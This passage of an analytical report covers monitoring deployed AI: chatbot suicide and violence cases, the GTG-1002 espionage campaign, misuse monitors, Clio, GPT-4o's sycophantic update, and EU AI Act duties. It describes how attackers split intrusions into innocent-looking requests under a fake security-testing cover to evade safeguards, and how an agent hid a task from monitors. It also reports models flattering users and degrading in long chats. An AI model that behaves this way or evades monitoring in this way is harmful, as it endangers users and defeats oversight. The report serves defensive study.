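The chatbot's safeguards may also weaken during a long conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, quoted in the *First Amended Complaint*, that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might offer a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. One likely reason is that a model continues the pattern of the text before it, so hundreds of intimate and agreeable messages can outweigh what it learned in training.

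The complaint cites test results that fit this explanation. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 percent on a test of how safely it handled requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5 percent on a later test that used multi-turn conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely on single prompts. If the later test also used harder questions, conversation length explains only part of the drop.

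An operator can guard against this drift by using one separate classifier to check each reply for dangerous content and another to review the whole conversation at intervals.

### Ending the conversation or bringing in a person

The Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. This would be quick and simple, and would stop the chatbot from giving dangerous information. But it could also leave someone alone in a crisis, or lead them to a less careful chatbot. The Raines allege that OpenAI made the opposite mistake in May 2024, when it replaced an instruction to refuse such discussions with one never to "change or quit the conversation".

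These aren't the only choices. A chatbot can refuse any information about methods and keep talking while the operator brings in a person. The responses that OpenAI has introduced or announced since August 2025 mostly follow this approach:

| Response | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a crisis line | The user | The user can ignore them |
| Switching to a slower model that reasons more carefully | Software | The second model can also make mistakes |
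| Alert to a parent | A human reviewer, then the parent | It reaches only parents who use the parental controls |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Someone an adult user has chosen | The user must choose them beforehand |
| Contact with emergency services | A human reviewer, then the police or an ambulance | A mistaken visit can frighten or endanger the user |

OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025 and announced the trusted contact feature in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It has been more hesitant to involve emergency services. In August 2025, it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. The next month, it said it would contact the authorities if a teenager was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents.

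OpenAI has published few measurements of how well these responses work. In October 2025, it reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. A 9 percent failure rate would still mean many failures if such conversations are common, and OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard. The test measured the model's replies, so it can't show whether fewer users came to harm. In February 2026, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no results.

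Human review at this scale would be expensive. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people. Five minutes of review for each would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but it would struggle to hire that many qualified people, and software would still have to choose which conversations reviewers read first.

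Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, argues that AI lacks the nuanced understanding to recognise distress and respond appropriately. The figures in the Raine complaint only partly support her, because the software seems to have recognised a great deal of distress, though its response was weaker.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family alleges that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that OpenAI warned neither them nor the authorities. His parents could have received an alert through ChatGPT's parental controls only if they had set them up. Many parents who see no reason to worry will not request alerts in advance,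 and the Habibs describe their son as happy and healthy.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff reviewed the conversations and closed the account but did not tell the police. Unlike in the Raine case, staff responded to the flag, and the dispute is about whether they did enough.

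OpenAI considered a referral but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*, citing anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen staff debated the case and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

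Victims' lawyers also allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the team in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that the head of that team took no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. The documents that might settle the dispute are not public. OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over material about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

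A test that requires a threat to be imminent is badly suited to a warning that comes eight months early, because someone can have a serious plan with no date. Distant plans are more often abandoned, which is a good reason to give them less weight, but an early warning also gives the police more time to visit, ask questions and check for weapons.

The rule for stopping an evaluation after an alert also applies to a referral, with one more factor because the police may fail to prevent the attack. A referral does more good than harm if

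p × s × H > C

where p is the probability of an attack, s the chance that the police would prevent it, H the harm of the attack and C the harm of an unnecessary visit. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the police would prevent half of them, a referral is justified whenever p exceeds 1 in 5,000. But at that threshold, nearly every visit would be to someone who was never going to attack anyone. Few people would accept this from a company that reads private conversations, even if the arithmetic favoured it. "Credible" therefore has to mean much more than 1 in 5,000, and some real attackers will fall below the line.

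Closing the shooter's account was a weak alternative because she opened a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had announced her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. A ban stops the conversations on one account, but it also stops the company from seeing what the person is planning there. OpenAI could have kept the account open and reviewed it closely, at the risk that ChatGPT would help with the plan. If OpenAI considered her dangerous enough to ban, it should at least have watched for her return.

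After the shooting, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It also promised stronger procedures for conversations that become "an imminent and credible risk". Because the risk must still be imminent, the change will help with a plan like this one only if reviewers interpret that word loosely. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn police, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports a claim that the company never delivered the promised reforms. The victims and their families have filed 37 suits. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them.

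### Objections to closer monitoring

Privacy is the most obvious objection. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and human review lets strangers read some of them. OpenAI gives privacy as a reason for restraint in contacting the police. Supporters of monitoring can reply that the company already stores and scores these conversations, so the added intrusion comes mainly from people reading them and telling outsiders. Operators can limit both by letting software do the first review, showing staff only the relevant passages, and telling a parent that their child may be in danger without forwarding the chat.

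False alarms are a stronger objection when the response is forceful. As with the classifiers for weapons, most flags can be wrong when real danger is rare. Reading an unneeded crisis line number takes a few seconds, but an unneeded police visit can be terrifying. CityNews reports that OpenAI cites the distress of unannounced visits as a reason to avoid over-enforcement. Companies can address this by matching the response to the evidence, with a gentler reply for weak signs and a call outside the company only for strong signs that a person has confirmed.

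The most difficult objection to monitoring is that it could deter people from seeking help. Someone who fears that a chatbot will call the police or their parents may stop mentioning suicide, leaving both the chatbot and the monitor with less information. Suppose alerts help 50 people a month but cause 500 others to stay silent. If at least one in ten of those 500 would have found help through the conversation, the policy does no good overall. The real numbers are hard to measure because logs don't show what people chose not to say.

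The trusted contact feature largely avoids this problem, because the user agrees in advance and chooses who is alerted. It is less suitable for a child, who may choose a friend of the same age. Alerting parents is usually right when a child is in serious danger, but it could make things worse if a parent is the cause of the distress. This is one reason to have a trained person read the conversation before an alert is sent. Operators should also explain plainly what triggers an alert, because users will otherwise imagine something worse.

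### What SB 243 requires

California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some others, but the definition is broad enough that it may well cover ChatGPT.

Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, operators must make clear that it is AI. For users they know to be minors, operators must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July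 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 might have changed little for Adam Raine if it had applied in 2025. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times. By March he averaged 3.7 hours a day on it, according to the *First Amended Complaint*, so he would have seen about one reminder a day. The duty to prevent harmful content would have mattered more, and the right to sue gives companies a reason to take it seriously. But the law doesn't require an operator to have a person read flagged conversations, or to alert a parent or emergency services. The annual count of referrals won't show whether anyone accepted the help, and it could be higher for an operator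 whose users ignore every referral than for one whose users get help after the first.

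## Harms that only stored records reveal

In the chatbot cases, one person's conversations held enough evidence to justify a response, but some harms become visible only when somebody compares many records. An attacker may split a job into many requests that each look like ordinary work, or a new version of a model may become slightly worse in millions of conversations at once. Checking each answer faster doesn't reveal these harms, so they are the strongest case for after-the-fact analysis.

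### An espionage campaign made of ordinary requests

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

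The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server for weaknesses or testing whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Only this software kept track of the whole attack. The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Real security firms make the same requests every day, so checking requests one at a time gave little evidence of an attack.

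Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the detection to Congress that December. According to his testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), it came within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. The company runs classifiers that look for hacking, as well as YARA rules, which search for known patterns of text or code. One of these systems prompted staff to investigate, but Graham did not say which. According to Anthropic, "the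 sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the alert depended on accumulated activity rather than a single revealing request.

The investigation took another ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. An account found on the last day could have been in use for more than three weeks. The investigation was far too slow to protect the organisations the group had already entered. The first alert may have come from a real-time system, but Anthropic still needed stored records to find the other accounts and the victims, some of whom may not have noticed anything.

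### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside experts complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. A typical indicator is the network address of a server that the attackers used. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish such evidence so that other defenders can look for signs of the same attack.

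Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had agreements to exchange them. Private sharing would help another large AI company search its records, but not a small business without such an agreement. Anthropic has since published a section of indicators in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), as part of its account of a Russian espionage group.

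The figure of 80 to 90 percent also drew criticism. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, thought the operation was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy, and that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework that directed Claude, which people had done. The percentage therefore depends on what one counts. The human share would be only a few percent of the working time in Anthropic's example, but much larger if it included building the framework. Claude also invented passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

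Anthropic's summary first put the attack's speed at "thousands of requests per second". The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a political motive and told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers with access to private models had chosen a well-monitored American service, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be noticed. If she is right, catching them is weak evidence that Anthropic could catch a group that tries to hide.

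None of these critics disputes that the group split its work into innocent-looking tasks, but only Anthropic has seen the full logs. Some of the evidence about who was responsible also came from those logs. According to Klein, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday, a pattern that can be seen only across many requests. The schedule is weak evidence on its own because anyone can imitate office hours, but Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not disclose.

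### Connecting requests and accounts

Researchers have since tested how well a monitor can detect misuse spread over many requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that scores each request, keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious ones, and has a language model read them together. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5.

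Judging whole users instead of single requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one. The monitor therefore also has to be capable enough to interpret the history it is given. False alarms were still common when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic, so a flag from such a monitor is a good reason to investigate an account but not to close it automatically.

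Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to detect harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent hid a secret task across a series of code changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked growing suspicion caught it. A running total of self-harm scores would use the same principle.

All of this assumes that the provider knows which requests belong together. Investigators can link accounts through a shared payment card, network address or unusual prompt. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies without reliable links of this kind. Every policy either failed to stop attacks or refused too many harmless requests.

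Links can also point to the wrong person. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and many strangers may copy the same prompt from a website. Anthropic described a case in which criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An account-based monitor would attribute all those requests to the company. Comparing them with the company's past activity could reveal the theft, and the provider could then replace the key without banning the company.

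### Grouping conversations by subject

An investigator needs a starting point to link accounts. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find groups of similar conversations without being told what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works.

A language model first summarises what each conversation is about, leaving out personal details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It begins with k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance

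Σ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and mᵢ is the centre of its group. A language model then gives each group a title and a short description, which analysts can browse.

In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another group of accounts all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a search for matching text would have missed several of the abusive operations, which Clio found because it compares meanings.

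In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Real conversations often wander between subjects, so Clio may do worse on them. Cost is a minor obstacle, since a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would pay about $490 daily.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection when Anthropic uses it to study general usage. A model omits private details from the conversation summaries and again from the group descriptions. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from summaries like these, gives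 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. If the test used that minimum, it could have produced at most 100 descriptions, and finding no leak in 100 would still allow a failure rate of about 3 percent.

Anthropic applies fewer privacy protections when it searches for abuse. It drops the size limits and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts, which it needs to do to ban spammers. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. Staff review suspicious groups before acting, because a group may contain innocent users.

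Clio is poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a type of abuse is absent. A small espionage campaign could easily go unnoticed in a large group of legitimate security tests. Clio is better suited to finding spam, because spammers need scale to make a profit and abuse at that scale is visible.

### Searching old records for a new pattern

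After investigators confirm one case, they can search stored records for earlier ones. Anthropic must have done something similar after detecting GTG-1002, because it could date the first offensive activity only from records made before the alert.

The search begins with a feature of the confirmed case, such as a server address or an odd phrase in the prompt. Investigators look for it in all the records they still have, read the matches, and use the real ones to find further accounts and features. They repeat the search with these until nothing new appears. The feature has to be fairly unusual. In 30 days of records from a service with a million requests a day, a feature that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 harmless requests would produce 300 false matches, which an analyst could read in about three days at five minutes each. A feature that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 would produce 30,000 false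 matches.

A language model can also search for patterns that have no fixed wording, such as requests to test passwords found on someone else's server. Running it on every record would take a lot of compute, so investigators can first apply a filter that needs less, as Anthropic does with its probe.

Retrospective search is particularly useful against attackers who change their methods. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. A detection rule based on the old version might fail to stop the new one, but it would still find earlier victims in stored records that the attackers couldn't alter.

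Finding victims late still helps, since they can change stolen passwords and close hidden ways into their systems, but it can't return their data. In the same report, one criminal operation went from first accessing a software company's systems to bulk theft within hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Without any attacker's involvement, the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

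OpenAI had tested the update offline with prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

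The A/B test could not have settled the matter, because people often enjoy being agreed with, and the flattery that makes a model worse may also raise its ratings. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. If a developer uses the same kind of feedback to train a model and to decide whether to release it, the release test is unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading.

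Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a measurement that could stop a release.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had taken roughly three days to recognise the problem and two to remove it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a few days could affect a very large number of conversations.

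The fault lay in how often, and to whom, the model said things like "Your plan sounds good", and a reviewer could see it only by comparing many answers from the old and new versions. Checking each answer on its own would have been of little use, because that is a reasonable reply to a good plan.

OpenAI says it relied on early usage, internal signals and user feedback, but does not say how much each contributed. User complaints may have contributed more than log analysis. The episode is therefore better evidence for watching a model closely after release than for a particular method of log analysis.

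### How many answers somebody has to review

A direct way to measure a problem like this is to have people grade a random sample of answers against a written standard. The sample must be random because complaints and flagged conversations come disproportionately from unusual users. If a language model does most of the grading, people should grade some of the same answers to find out how often the model is wrong.

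The size of the sample depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose graders normally find it in a share b of answers, and the share rises by d. The number they find in n answers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(n·b·(1 − b)). Requiring an excess of three standard deviations gives

n·d = 3·√(n·b·(1 − b)), and therefore n = 9·b·(1 − b) / d²

If a harm doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, n is about 90,000. In that many answers, graders would normally find 9 harmful ones, give or take 3, and after the change they would find 18 on average. For a service with a million answers a day, the times are:

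| Change | Answers needed | If graders review every answer | If they review 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, perfect grader | 90,000 | About 2 hours | 9 days |
| The same rise, but the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 | About 990,000 | About 1 day | About 99 days |
| A behaviour rises from 5% to 10%, perfect grader | About 170 | 15 seconds | 25 minutes |

Even a small rate of false flags from the grader hides the change. With one false flag per 1,000 answers, the grader normally flags 11 answers in 10,000, only one of them harmful, so one more is hard to notice. People can solve this by reading just the flagged answers. In 90,000 answers there would be about 100, which one person could read in under two hours at a minute each. Once the false flags were discarded, the first row of the table would apply again, provided that the grader hadn't missed any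 harmful answers.

The last row is closer to the GPT-4o case, although its percentages are invented. If sycophancy had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, a few hundred graded answers from the A/B test would probably have shown it. OpenAI had enough data but had not asked its graders to look for sycophancy.

Comparing separate blocks of 90,000 answers is a fairly crude way to watch for a change. The rise may begin in the middle of a block, and even if it begins at the start, the count reaches 18 only about half the time. The cumulative-sum test, which comes from factory quality control, works with much smaller batches. It adds up how far each batch exceeds an allowance, so a small rise that persists eventually triggers an alarm:

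Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of harmful answers in batch t, k is the allowance, and the alarm sounds when the total S passes a limit h. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of batches with few harmful answers can't cancel out a later rise.

If batches of 10,000 answers average one harmful answer in normal times and two after the change, the standard allowance is k = (2 − 1) / ln(2/1), or about 1.44. In normal times, each batch lowers the total by an average of 0.44, and the total stays near zero. After the change, each batch raises it by an average of 0.56. With a limit of 8, the alarm would come after roughly 14 batches, or a little over three hours if graders review everything. A lower limit would give an earlier alarm but also more false alarms.

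An alarm shows that the rate has changed but not why. Users may have started asking different questions, perhaps because of an election or the start of a school term. Keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version helps separate the causes. If the rate rises only among users on the new version, the update almost certainly caused the rise.

### From stored records back to inline checks

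Findings from logs can improve inline checks. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier. OpenAI responded to the sycophancy episode by testing for sycophancy before release and letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, so such a test works like an inline check on a whole model.

Stored conversations can also reveal where a classifier is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags in each of Clio's groups. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers were probably missing something in groups with high ratings and few flags, and they did overlook many translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, and Dungeons & Dragons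 players discussing their characters' fighting abilities. The comparison can't expose a mistake that the rating model shares with the classifiers.

Developers can add the confirmed mistakes and similar-looking harmless conversations to the classifier's training examples, then test the new version on stored traffic before deploying it.

Training a classifier on examples works less well when an attack is split into ordinary requests, because no single request contains anything for the classifier to learn. A provider could instead give each account a suspicion score based on its history and use that score in the inline check. A request to scan a server would go through immediately if it came from an established security firm, but would be held for review if the account had recently behaved like GTG-1002. The provider could also ask for proof that the customer has permission to test the server.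 This would have directly tested the attackers' cover story, though it would also mean some paperwork for honest testers.

It is hard to tell how much these improvements have helped. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards. The safeguards may be working, but some attackers may have gone undetected, and others may not have needed the stronger models.

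### When nobody keeps the logs

None of these methods works on conversations that the provider has deleted. Clio excludes certain trusted organisations that have zero-retention agreements with Anthropic. They may have good reasons for these agreements, such as protecting medical records or trade secrets. But if someone steals one of their access keys, the provider has to rely on real-time checks because it can't search past conversations for misuse.

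How long the provider keeps records also matters, as with EchoLeak. In the case where criminals used a key for three weeks, a provider that kept records for only seven days would already have lost the first two weeks of records on the day the misuse ended.

A provider can protect privacy by deleting the text of conversations and keeping only counts and classifier scores. The counts are enough to run a cumulative-sum test on a harm the provider already measures. They can't be used to measure a new harm, because a violence score doesn't measure sycophancy. If OpenAI had kept only its existing scores in April 2025, it would have had no earlier rate of sycophancy to compare with the new one. Graders can measure the earlier rate if the conversations are stored.

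One compromise is to keep a small random sample of full conversations for longer, with identifying details removed. Ten thousand conversations a month would be plenty for measuring sycophancy. But that sample would contain only about one example of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and would probably not include any conversations from a particular attacker.

Keeping everything is risky because thieves may steal private conversations and people inside the company with access may misuse them. A company can limit both risks by deleting most text after a short time while letting investigators preserve the records of suspicious accounts. This approach would have worked for GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected within two weeks, but not for a campaign that stayed hidden for months.

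Some records never reach a provider. Saade thought it would make more sense for a state group to build its AI tools in-house, and anyone can run a freely available model on private machines. The Hugging Face investigators were lucky to recover the agents' own logs from an outside computer. Victims would usually have only the traces the attack left on their own systems.

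## The EU AI Act: duties to record, to oversee and to report

Investigators can only analyse records that were kept. For high-risk AI systems, the European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. "High-risk" covers a list of uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and ranking emergency calls, and certain safety components of products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

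An office assistant, a coding agent or a general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so these duties would probably not have covered EchoLeak, the PocketOS deletion or Adam Raine's conversations. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents.

### Later starting dates and missing standards

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for product components.

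The postponement covers the articles on logging, oversight and security, but not Article 72, on monitoring after sale, or Article 73, on reporting. According to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum, FPF (2026), the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to provisions without their own date. Articles 72 and 73 therefore formally apply already. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, so the two articles probably have little effect before December 2027.

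According to the Omnibus, one reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Act requires providers to record "relevant" events but, for most systems, does not list them. Until a harmonised standard for logging is available, each provider has to decide what to record and in how much detail. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before many providers will need a plan.

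Older systems can be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a provider first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, banks can keep buying and using the same model without the required logs until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### What each duty requires

Under *Article 12* of the amended Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these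 logs to study false matches, but not necessarily missed ones, because the Act doesn't require them to include inputs that produced no match.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. When Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, six months of logs would have reached back to December 2024, before the researchers found the flaw. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in use. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

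*Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently catches 80 percent of false matches, 4 percent will get past both. But two people who trust the software too much tend to make the same mistakes. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement for police and border control.

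Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers can achieve robustness with backups or fail-safe plans. They must take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the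 system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule is especially important for language models, because their failures are already hard to reproduce.

| Article | Requirement | Main purpose | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Record events automatically | Evidence | None for reading the logs |
| 19 and 26 | Keep logs; monitor use and suspend a risky system | Evidence and detection | Six months' storage at least |
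| 14 | Let people override or stop the system | Prevention | None |
| 15 | Withstand faults and attacks | Prevention | None |
| 72 | Analyse performance after sale | Detection | None |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Evidence for authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness |

Some sectors have narrower reporting duties under the Act. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, operators of critical infrastructure that already report under the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity law would have to report under the AI Act only when fundamental rights are violated. Another firm, Freshfields, says the Commission's draft guidance would require a deployer to take over the reporting if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours.

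### One harmful decision on the clock

Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank 1,000 emergency calls a day. The software wrongly gives a stroke patient low priority, the ambulance comes late, and the patient dies. A month later, a hospital review traces the death to the ranking.

| Time after the ranking | What happens | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Within a second | The system logs the call and its rank | 12 |
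| The next minute or so | The dispatcher can still override the rank | 14 |
| Day 30 | The review finds the error, and the service suspends the system and informs the provider and the authorities | 26 |
| By day 40 | The provider reports the death | 73 |
| By day 47 | The authority takes appropriate measures | 73 |
| After six months | The service may delete the log | 26 |

The Act does not set the date of the review. If the same fault affects 1 call in 10,000, it will misrank about three more calls in those 30 days. A weekly check of patients who died after receiving a low rank would reduce the expected number of additional misranked calls to less than one. Reporting on the day of the review instead of ten days later would not protect more of this service's callers, because the service has already suspended the system, but it could protect callers elsewhere if other services use the same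 software.

The reporting deadlines all start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a company that rarely looks for failures can report them later. Articles 26 and 72 limit this delay by requiring deployers and providers to monitor their systems, but neither sets a minimum frequency. If the hospital took seven months to review the death, the service might already have legally deleted the log.

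Only the dispatcher could have saved this patient, and only by noticing within about a minute that the rank was wrong. Article 14 requires systems to help people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on software, but awareness may not be enough. A dispatcher who has accepted hundreds of correct ranks may develop the same approval fatigue as the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment. The service could send any call mentioning possible stroke symptoms to a second dispatcher, though this would take some staff time and cause some false alarms.

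Suspending the system also carries a risk, because dispatchers must then rank every call themselves. If they misjudge 3 calls in 10,000, suspension will triple this kind of error. A "safe state" therefore requires a fallback that works well, so an ambulance service needs dispatchers who still practise ranking calls without the software.

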